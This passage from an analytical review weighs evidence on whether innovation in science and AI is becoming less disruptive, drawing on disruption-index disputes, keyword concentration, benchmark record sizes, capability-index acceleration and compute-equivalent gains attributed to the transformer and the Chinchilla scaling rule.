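In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive. They used 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies on the subject. The average disruption score fell for both papers and patents, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed about level. A later study in the inventory, which covered 41 million papers, also found a stable number of highly disruptive papers, while the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020.

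These results support the claim that radical work makes up a smaller share of research as a field matures, but count against the claim that less of it appears each year. They also fit the claim that the average researcher produces less of it, since the number of scientists grew enormously over the same decades. But the *Nature* data end two years before AlexNet, so they cannot show what happened to AI after deep learning became widely used.

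Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the measured decline in disruptiveness comes from papers recorded without references. If such papers were common in the early years and became rarer, the average score would fall even if scientists had not changed how they work. Holst's team checked 100 papers listed without references in SciSciNet, a large database, and found that 93 did have references.

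The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They looked for the same 100 papers in Web of Science, the database behind their own results, which contained 48 of them and had recorded the references correctly for 45. They also found that a fifth of the items they could match from the critics' SciSciNet sample to other databases were not research. The critics' data included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Captain Underpants books. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself produce the fall in papers without references.

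When Park and colleagues removed every paper without references from SciSciNet, disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, average team size rose by 28 points. They then ran the critics' regression on the original data and found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 for papers, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Another part of the dispute concerns randomly rewired citation networks, in which the links between papers are shuffled but each paper keeps the same number of references and citations. Holst's team found that the average index fell in both the random and the real network, and took this as proof that the decline was an artefact. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling leaves *R* almost unchanged, so the two averages would necessarily move together. With *R* removed from the formula, disruptiveness declined in the real network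 but stayed flat in the random one.

The reply makes a good case that missing references don't explain the whole decline, but it is less persuasive about the size of the remaining decline. Park and colleagues point out that the fall of 0.082 is comparable to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But that gap is small on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests that the index is poor at picking out great work. Reference lists have also grown longer, which may lower scores. A study in the inventory by Petersen and others controlled for such changes and found that trends from 1995 to 2015 were close to noise. Wu and colleagues correctly object that this period comes after the steepest part of the decline, but most of modern AI also comes after it.

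The inventory's long list of supporting studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors, many of the studies use the same few databases, and the inventory lists the critique by Holst's team among the studies that found a decline, because the critique's regressions show one. Some of the studies use other evidence, such as the similarity of car models or the wording of patents, and these are harder to dismiss.

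*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) attributes most of the reported decline in disruptive patents to the omission of citations to patents from before 1976, when the database begins. A patent from 1980 would lose most of its references this way and look disruptive for the same reason as the paper with the missing reference list. Restoring the older citations leaves only a marginal decline.

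### Results for AI

The inventory includes four studies that follow disruptiveness in AI over time. Cao and Cai (2026) examined American AI patents. In a master's thesis, *Disruption in Marketing academia*, Van Zutphen (2023) compared papers on marketing with papers on AI. The other two studies are from 2024 and both have a first author named Tang, but one uses citations and the other uses the content of papers.

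| Study | Material | Years | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Cai | US patents | 1976–2020 | Falls over the last two decades in nearly all branches of AI |
| van Zutphen | Papers | 1980–2020 | Falls in the most recent years |
| Tang and others, citations | 646,100 papers | 1950–2019 | Falls until 2014, then rises |
| Tang and others, content | 665,000 papers | 1961–2023 | Falls |

Three of the four studies found a recent decline, while the Tang citation study reports an upturn soon after AlexNet. Deep learning could plausibly have caused a rise, because researchers who adopted it had little reason to keep citing the methods it replaced. Another study in the inventory, by Singh and others, found that disruptiveness across 175 research fields was highest when a field was new and fell as it matured. A rise would fit that pattern if deep learning made AI a young field again. But the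 upturn rests largely on papers whose scores were provisional. Microsoft stopped updating the database behind the Tang study in 2021, so papers published after 2016 had less than the usual five years to collect citations.

Cao and Cai's data also start in 1976, but that is less likely to explain the decline they find in AI patents, because the decline is recent and few patents from the 2000s depend mainly on inventions from before 1976. A bigger concern is identifying which patents are about AI. Stanford SCCEI's research brief *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that the US patent office's classifier finds fewer than 40% of true AI patents, and that nearly 60% of the patents it selects are not about AI. A trend based on that classifier would partly reflect other kinds of software.

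Changes in who does the research may also lower the scores. A 2025 study followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive and less novel papers. Such moves would lower the average score even if good ideas were no harder to find.

### Bigger teams and longer reference lists

AI papers now have more authors and cite more earlier work than they used to. Both trends appear in data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, on 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences. The increase was steeper in a separate group of 1,422 prominent preprints. Both trends fit the burden of knowledge, so they give some support to the per-researcher version.

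The support is weak because neither trend measures output per researcher. If teams double in size and everyone also puts their name on twice as many papers, the total number of papers divided by the number of researchers stays the same. Students now face pressure to publish more, and joining other people's projects is an easy way to do it. Reference lists can grow because there are more papers to cite and search engines make them easier to find.

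Longer reference lists also affect the disruption index. When a paper cites more works, later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of those works too, which raises *B*. More papers also cite one of those works without citing the paper itself, which raises *R*. A fall in the index for AI may therefore be partly a second measurement of the trend towards longer lists.

### Whether the index detects the transformer

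The transformer is a simple test of the index because it is widely agreed to have replaced an earlier design. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) tracked research on language processing from 2013 to 2022. The share of papers using recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022. The share using transformers rose from zero to 47%.

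The average scores on three versions of the disruption index, covering 3,967 papers, stayed close to zero throughout. A single paper would hardly change an average over so many, so the scores of individual landmark papers are more informative. The 2014 paper that introduced attention to translation networks scored 0.10, and BERT scored −0.06. The transformer paper has no usable score because the database splits it into several records.

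BERT's negative score makes sense because papers that cite BERT usually cite the transformer paper too. The index measures whether a paper displaces its own references, which is narrower than whether it changed the field. A radical innovation that openly builds on a famous predecessor will therefore look like a refinement. Given the near-zero scores around the transformer, a flat or falling index in AI is poor evidence that radical innovation has slowed.

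Ustyuzhanin and colleagues propose reading abstracts instead. They had a language model judge whether each paper assumed the established approach, argued against it or reported its limitations, and they raised an alarm when the share of papers in any one of these groups rose far above its earlier level. In language research the alarm came in early 2016, five quarters before the transformer. It was set off by papers relying on recurrent networks, whose share had climbed from about 20% to 62%, so it detected the old design at the height of its popularity. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues call this anticipation, but any design that became popular would presumably set off the alarm, whether or not a replacement was coming.

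The method did better in computer vision. Papers arguing against hand-designed features crossed the threshold in early 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. So the wording of abstracts can reveal a paradigm change years before five-year citation scores are available. The researchers tested only two changes, both chosen because they were already famous, and two are too few to show whether such changes are becoming rarer.

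### Concentration in computer science

In the largest study of wording, a preprint, Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas the next one would have come from.

The researchers measured attention by picking the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, those frequent in that abstract but uncommon in others. They then counted how many papers each word represented in a given year and calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, with no visible change after AlexNet, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Using five or fifteen keywords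 per paper gave the same upturn. Citations also became more unequal, and their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

Researchers also moved towards AI. Lu's team assigned each author to AI, systems or theory for each year, based on where most of that person's papers were, and found 918,862 changes of field. Of these, 53.81% ended in AI. Only the other 46.19% could have been departures from AI, so it gained at least 70,000 more moves than it lost. AI had a net gain in each of the 36 years covered, so the total does not show that the transformer started the movement. AI's share of computer-science papers did shift recently, rising from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

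The paper describes the typical person who switches to AI as mid-career, with the probability of switching peaking at age 31.8. But its supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first publication, so someone who first published at 25 would reach the peak at about 57, well past mid-career.

The rise in concentration is evidence that computer science has become less varied, as one would expect of a field settling on a dominant design. A radical innovation is one that later work builds on, so attention will concentrate after every successful one, and the rise is therefore not evidence that radical innovation has slowed. The keyword data cannot show whether this concentration makes the next radical innovation less likely.

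### New nouns as new ideas

To study the supply of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated every noun as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as a new idea the first time it is stable and as dead after three years in a row without being stable, though it can come back. The number of active ideas is all nouns that have ever been stable, minus those currently dead.

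The share of stable nouns that were new jumped after AlexNet and the transformer, then declined each time. AI produced more new ideas than the rest of computer science, and its lead widened with the transformer wave, while other fields fell below their pre-2012 level. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling, then dropped modestly below it after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. Since large language models arrived, the number of active ideas has started to bend downward before reaching the new ceiling. Lu and colleagues caution that the period after 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

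This measure would often miss landmark ideas in AI that are already known to be radical. "Attention" was an ordinary word in abstracts long before translation networks used it, "transformer" almost certainly appeared in earlier papers about electrical equipment, and "human feedback" is made of two old words. The measure can also pick up words that don't reflect radical ideas. "COVID" must have passed the ten-paper test in computer science in 2020, and the name of any popular product or dataset can pass it too.

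Lu's team repeated the analysis with noun phrases and found the same cycles. Phrases are a better measure than single words because "large language model" can count as new even though each of its words is old. But most new terms still come from follow-up work. After BERT, researchers published RoBERTa, DistilBERT, BioBERT and many others, each with its own name and most with the same basic design. Incremental innovation within a paradigm should therefore produce a burst of new vocabulary after a breakthrough, followed by a decline. The cycles are plausible evidence that refinements become less varied as a paradigm ages, but we can infer little from them about how often new paradigms appear.

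The field's growth also distorts the series. Ten papers are one in 5,000 if a field publishes 50,000 a year, and one in 50,000 if it publishes 500,000, so a noun can qualify in later years by appearing in a much smaller share of papers. This raises the number of new nouns, but it also adds rare old nouns to the total used to calculate the share. The share of new nouns can therefore fall while their number rises, so the measure bears on the share version of the claim and not directly on the yearly version.

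The data for the last few years are right-censored. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers use it in 2025, and the data come from a copy of the OpenAlex database made in December 2025, before it could include all of that year's papers. No noun can count as stable in 2025, since that would require papers from 2026. Some of the recent downturn may disappear once the database is complete.

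The claim that exhaustion gets steeper with each period also depends on very few observations. Lu's team fitted a separate curve to each period, with six parameters: a starting level, a ceiling, a growth rate, a midpoint, the year decline begins and the speed of decline. The AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only six yearly observations. A curve with that many parameters can match six points closely whatever the underlying process, so the fit cannot confirm the theory, and the comparison with the next period is unreliable.

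As a check, the team applied the same measures to structural biology, which was recently transformed first by a sharper form of electron microscopy and then by AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. New nouns rose and fell around both. The second peak was lower, but the number of active ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, apparently because it revived research that had nearly stopped. This supports a pattern of cycles better than the theory that stronger breakthroughs leave fewer active ideas behind.

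The paper also simulates conferences that require people who submit more papers to review more. Accepted papers gradually cluster around the tastes of the most prolific authors. Much of this result follows from the assumptions, because the simulated reviewers penalise papers outside their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as low-quality papers. The team offers the result only as an illustration.

### Sudden shifts in topic

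In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that several AI research topics changed abruptly, which one might not expect if the field had settled into steady refinement. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025, when they made up 19% of the total. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly from 138 papers to 1,202, only slightly faster than the conferences themselves.

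The study also found signs that research was concentrating on a few topics. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the five largest topics took up a growing share of papers, and older specialities, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intended, stagnated or shrank. This agrees with the keyword results from Lu's team, although both studies cover the same boom in language models.

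Khanbayov and Kurban then tried to predict which topics would take off. Their rule selects a topic if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these limits using data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. They counted a topic as having exploded if its yearly total at least tripled by 2025.

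| | Exploded | Did not explode | Share that exploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the rule | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| Not selected | 11 | 141 | 7% |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 13.5% |

Topics selected by the rule were nearly four times as likely to explode as the others, but almost three-quarters of the selected topics did not explode. The rule also missed 11 of the 30 topics that did. One of these was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which was too old to meet the first condition.

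Even this modest success may be overstated. One of the five cases that inspired the conditions, a method for representing 3D scenes called Gaussian splatting, took off in 2024, within the test period. Tripling is also a low bar. The conferences grew from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, and one that raised its share by a third would have tripled and counted as having "exploded".

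The rule selected 126 topics in the 2025 data. If it performs as it did before, about 34 of them will explode. The candidates include reasoning, AI agents and state-space models. State-space models come closest to a potential radical innovation in this report's sense, because they could replace the transformer, but they accounted for only 42 papers in 2025. An explosion in agents or reasoning could happen within the present paradigm.

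Surges in topics also come long after the ideas behind them. Language models came to dominate these conferences from 2023, six years after the transformer was introduced and just after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The date of a surge shows when researchers adopted an idea rather than when somebody first had it. Surges could also become more frequent because a field has more researchers and faster communication, even if it produces radical ideas no faster.

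## Benchmark records and research effort

Unlike a surge in papers, which shows that researchers have taken up an idea, benchmark scores show whether their systems improved. Dividing the improvement in scores by the number of people working on the benchmark gives a measure of research productivity, so benchmarks are mainly evidence on whether innovation per researcher slows. They are weaker evidence on breakthroughs per year, because a refinement can set a record as easily as a radical innovation can.

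### More researchers, the same pace

The first attempt at this for machine learning was a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which compared progress on 93 benchmarks with the number of different people publishing on each subject. According to Clancy, the number of researchers in computer vision rose about tenfold, while progress on the field's 56 measures did not visibly speed up. If ten times as many people make progress at the same rate, each contributes about a tenth as much. Besiroglu found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs (data about networks).

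As with corn yields, the extra researchers may have been working on something else. For that to explain the result, the share of vision researchers trying to raise these scores would need to have fallen by 90%, which is a little easier to believe than a similar fall among corn breeders. Once deep networks could recognise images reliably, many newcomers presumably worked on applications such as medical scans, and they would count as vision authors without ever trying to set a record.

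In a later critique of this kind of measurement, *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that a count of researchers leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which also drives progress in software. The count also depends on who is included. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the best engines or everybody who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group often grows far faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group makes productivity appear to fall faster.

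It is also hard to show that research effort causes progress when both rise smoothly. In the American productivity data used by Bloom and colleagues, the two are so closely correlated that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three would for separating the effect of research effort from that of past progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that these data are only weak evidence that the measured effort influenced productivity at all.

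They had better luck with Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers log every test they run. Its playing strength from 2013 to 2024 can be converted into a saving in computing power, meaning how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. The equation is close to the one used earlier for breakthroughs:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the software and *I* is research effort, measured here by the number of tests a day. Because the left side is a percentage growth rate, β is one higher than it would be in the earlier equation. In the best fit, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so doubling the number of tests a day speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 28%. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort, or about 0.8 times as fast for Stockfish.

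That ratio summarizes how quickly research gets harder. For the American economy it is about 0.25. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites the same group for a value of around 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer vision. It gives the parameter derived from that value roughly a tenfold uncertainty. Any finite ratio means that steady percentage growth requires ever more effort, so even 1.25 is consistent with falling research productivity. But at that value, research would be much more rewarding in AI software than in the economy as a whole.

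The chess data also contain one obvious jump, in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. This was plausibly a radical innovation for a chess engine, and it came after years of steady tuning. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical process that permits sudden jumps, but a jump like this was still uncommon in their simulations. The estimate of 0.8 is useful for projecting ordinary improvements to an engine, but nobody could have forecast the neural network from the data before 2020.

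### Computing power and people

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include computing power directly. They found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have each doubled about every ten years over several decades, while computing resources have doubled about every two. To explain the five-to-one ratio, they borrow a standard formula from economics:

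Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of people and *A* is productivity. Under competitive conditions, 1 − α equals the share of an industry's income that goes to its workers. In American research and development firms this share is about 80%, so α is 0.2, compared with about 0.45 for the whole economy. Doubling the computing power raises output by 2^0.2, or 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. If computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 years.

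The match is close, and the researchers did not choose α to fit the output data. But computing power alone accounts for the entire ten-year doubling, without any growth in the workforce. If the number of researchers grew by even 3% a year, output should double in about seven and a half years. In this formula, only a fall in *A* could have offset the extra researchers and kept the doubling time at ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk hold *A* constant apart from random variation. Papers and patents mostly ran above their fitted curve in the early decades and usually below it in the last one, as they would if *A* were slowly declining.

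Benchmark scores did the opposite. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of them, similar to a stock market index, from 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset. It doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the long-run rate for papers. One reason may be that the index also rises when researchers introduce a new benchmark, so part of its growth comes from measuring more things.

The other likely reason is that AI took a growing share of all computing power, whereas that share is constant in the model. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the compute used to train milestone models doubled about every six months over those years. Dividing half a year by 0.2 gives two and a half years, which is close to the observed doubling time of the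 benchmark measures. Faster growth in computing may therefore be enough to explain the faster progress on benchmarks.

None of this identifies radical innovations. A paper on RoBERTa counts as much as the paper on the transformer, and *L* includes all American computer scientists and systems analysts, most of whom have never worked on AI. The study provides better evidence that inputs have to grow several times as fast as output than it does about which ideas produced that output.

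### How the size of records changes

Averages can hide a change in the mix of large and small advances. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked at individual records instead. They first studied speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records are plentiful and carefully kept. They then applied a similar method to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using data up to November 2021.

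The method starts by converting each error rate *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This puts a fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% on a more comparable footing, since both roughly halve the remaining errors. The size of an improvement is the drop in log odds from one record to the next. The researchers then fit

ln(size of the *t*-th improvement) = α + β·ln(*t*) + ε

where α sets the level and varies between benchmarks, β controls how fast improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. Taking exponentials, the typical size is e^α·t^β, which is a power law. The average α came out at −1.545 and β at −0.573. The table uses those values, with a standard deviation of 1.08 for ε. The last column is the chance that an improvement is at least as large as the typical first one.

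| Improvement on a benchmark | Typical size in log odds | An error rate of 20% falls to | Chance of matching the typical first improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.21 | 16.8% | 50% |
| 2nd | 0.14 | 17.8% | 36% |
| 5th | 0.08 | 18.7% | 20% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 19.1% | 11% |

So on any one benchmark, large jumps become rarer with each record. The bottom row is the least certain, because benchmarks had fewer than four improvements on average and none had more than 13. There is also too little data to show that the decline follows a power law. An exponential decline predicted the last record on each benchmark almost as well, with an average error of 17.3%, compared with 16.9% for the power law. Predicting no improvement gave an average error of 24%.

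Improvements on machine-learning benchmarks, where β is −0.57, also shrank more slowly than those in speedrunning, where it is about −0.93. If β is below −1, the remaining improvements add up to a finite total and the record approaches a limit. At −0.57, their sum grows without limit, although more and more slowly. Erdil and Sevilla take this as a sign that benchmark scores were still far from the best possible. They expect a sharper slowdown as scores get closer to that point, but saw none by 2021.

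Their best-known result is that an improvement ten times the recent size should happen about once in 50 records. The figure comes from the spread of ε. With a standard deviation of about 1, roughly 2% of improvements are more than two standard deviations above the typical size. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of e², or about 7.4, which they round up to ten. A full tenfold jump would be somewhat rarer, happening about once in 60 records if the standard deviation is 1.08 and once in 95 if it is 1.

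The model cannot show whether such jumps are becoming rarer relative to the trend, because ε has the same spread for every record. It also cannot show whether large jumps across the field are becoming rarer each year, because researchers keep introducing benchmarks, and each new one starts again at the top of the table. A field could keep making large jumps at a steady rate simply by changing what it measures.

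A large jump is also a poor sign of a radical innovation. AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a gap of 0.68 in log odds. That is about three times the typical first improvement, but the fitted values imply that about one in seven first improvements on an average benchmark would be that large. The result that set off the deep-learning boom would therefore hardly stand out in this dataset. An easy trick that exploits a flaw in a new benchmark, meanwhile, could produce a much bigger jump and have no lasting importance.

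Erdil and Sevilla also compared the timing of records with a simple model of fishing out. Suppose researchers try ideas at a constant rate, drawn at random from a fixed pool, and set a record whenever an idea beats all the earlier ones. If the current record beats 90% of the pool, it takes about ten tries to beat. The new record will on average beat 95% of the pool, so the next takes about 20 tries. In the long run, the wait between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record.

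Instead, the gaps between records were constant or grew slowly. One explanation is that researchers were trying ideas at a rapidly rising rate, which implies that productivity per attempt fell. The other is that the pool of ideas improved as people learned what worked, which implies that past discoveries keep making new ones easier. Both fit the dates of the records equally well. Erdil and Sevilla recognise this problem, noting that a varying rate of attempts could fit almost any series of records.

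### The faster pace since 2024

These studies all rely mostly on data from before reasoning models. The broadest current measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

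In September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was also almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate straight lines for the two kinds of model gave the best predictions overall, though several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well.

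The fourth measure, an index built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to write working code and have no outside tools. The other three measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may have sped up less, or not at all.

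Scores began rising more than twice as fast, which seems to count against the idea that AI has run out of breakthroughs, especially as the number of notable models fell over much of the same period. Reasoning is the obvious candidate for a radical innovation behind the change, but some of the acceleration could come from spending more on methods that already existed. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers had models write out their reasoning, gave them more computing time per answer, and used far more reinforcement learning.

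Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year. If that rate held while the index kept rising by 14 points a year, the points gained per unit of compute would fall by about 60% annually. This is only a rough indication of research productivity, because much of that capacity serves customers rather than researchers, and a point near the top of the scale may represent a larger advance than one near the bottom. Spending and staff have also increased, so the index could rise faster even while productivity per researcher falls.

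More compute can also raise scores without any new idea. Douglas and Verstyuk cite studies in which the performance of a fixed type of model grows in proportion to training compute raised to a power of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. If the exponent is 0.1, doubling performance takes about a thousand times as much compute. That is very expensive, but a company with enough money can do it with an existing design.

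Research effort has become harder to measure since Besiroglu counted authors, because AI systems now do some of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI's contribution to research as a product of the systems' capability and the compute used to run them. It calls the link from capability to research effort the hardest part of its model to measure and says the relevant science is still "in its infancy". Counting only human researchers would now understate the effort and therefore overstate productivity.

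Very different patterns of innovation and spending could have produced the same curve in the index. One radical innovation in 2024, followed by two years of refinement on rising budgets, could produce a jump and then a steeper line. A series of new methods, each adding a few points, could produce much the same curve, and so could larger budgets alone if they grew fast enough. To tell these apart, researchers have to hold compute fixed and change the method.

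## How much of the progress came from a few large changes

A list of landmarks gives every entry the same weight, even if one improved AI a hundred times as much as another. Researchers can estimate how much each innovation added by holding compute fixed and changing the method. These estimates are mainly relevant to the yearly version of the claim, because they show how often large changes occurred.

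### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise for an old method to match a better one. If a model takes 600 days to reach a given score with the old method and 200 days with the new one on the same chips, the gain is 600/200 = 3.

If the new method has a gain of 3 and another, independent innovation has a gain of 2, together they give a gain of 3 × 2 = 6. Because gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each innovation's share. The new method contributes log 3/log 6, or 61% of the total, and the other innovation contributes 39%.

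For language models, the score is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results on three standard bodies of text for models from 2012 to 2023. They had enough information to use 231 models, and fitted an equation of this form:

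L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the date in years. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods let developers do more with each weight and each word. The remaining letters are constants. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

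To isolate the transformer, the team added a term that lowers the loss by a fixed proportion whenever a model is one. The best estimate was a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. As a share of all algorithmic gains over the nine years, that is

log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 20%

or nearly two years of progress at the average pace. The estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7, which corresponds to a share between 12% and 39%. On a translation benchmark, an earlier comparison by other researchers had put the transformer's gain over a 2014 design at 61.

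Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had slowed, by letting its rate change at the start of a chosen year. For every year they tried, from 2016 to 2020, the central estimate of the rate was higher after the cutoff than before, though the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no clear slowdown after the transformer, but had too little data to rule out a modest change in either direction.

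This is limited evidence that ideas kept coming at a steady rate, because the equation models progress as a function of the date. It attributes any gain in 2022 to that year's methods, even if the gain comes from an older method that works better on a larger computer.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

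| Modern component | Predecessor | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before the attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | The schedule used in 2017 | Under 1.05 |

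Even these figures overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together to imitate a transformer from 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times. The measured gain was 1.33 times using fitted curves and 2.7 times using individual training runs. Removing one part from a design tuned around it makes the part look more valuable than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

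The team took estimates of some other gains from published work. They put the largest, from mixture of experts, at no more than twofold. In this design, each word passes through only some of the model's weights. At small scale, all the changes they tested or found in the literature gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

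Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, they fitted the relation between compute *C* and the loss above its unavoidable minimum, which they took to be 1.9:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

A larger α means that extra compute helps more. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the modern transformer's and solving for the ratio of their compute shows that the transformer's gain grows in proportion to

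C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The experiments roughly match this, with an advantage of about 6 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16.

The other large change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a rule that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team introduced a model called Chinchilla and showed that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Later work found that the 2020 rule was wrong partly because the OpenAI team had based it on small models and left some of those models' weights out of the count.

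Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching rules. It gives these values:

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

At around 10^19 operations, the two rules lead to almost the same model, so someone comparing them at that scale would have seen no reason to switch.

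### The total

The current version of the study estimates a total gain over an LSTM of about 3,360-fold at the compute of a typical notable model from 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else the team included | 2.6 | 12% |

So two changes account for 88% of the measured progress, and the transformer alone for nearly three-quarters, compared with a fifth in the earlier estimate. The disagreement is largely about when to credit the transformer. A LessWrong post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then only scale it up until 2025, by which time its advantage over the LSTM has grown tenfold. Nobody improves the algorithm in those seven years, but a method based on dates would record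 progress of about 39% a year.

The effect could be large enough to matter when testing for a slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as it has, a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year without any new idea. On a log scale, that is nearly half the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured. When the comparison is with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models shows no such growth. A steady rate of algorithmic progress after 2017 is therefore weak evidence of a steady supply of innovations.

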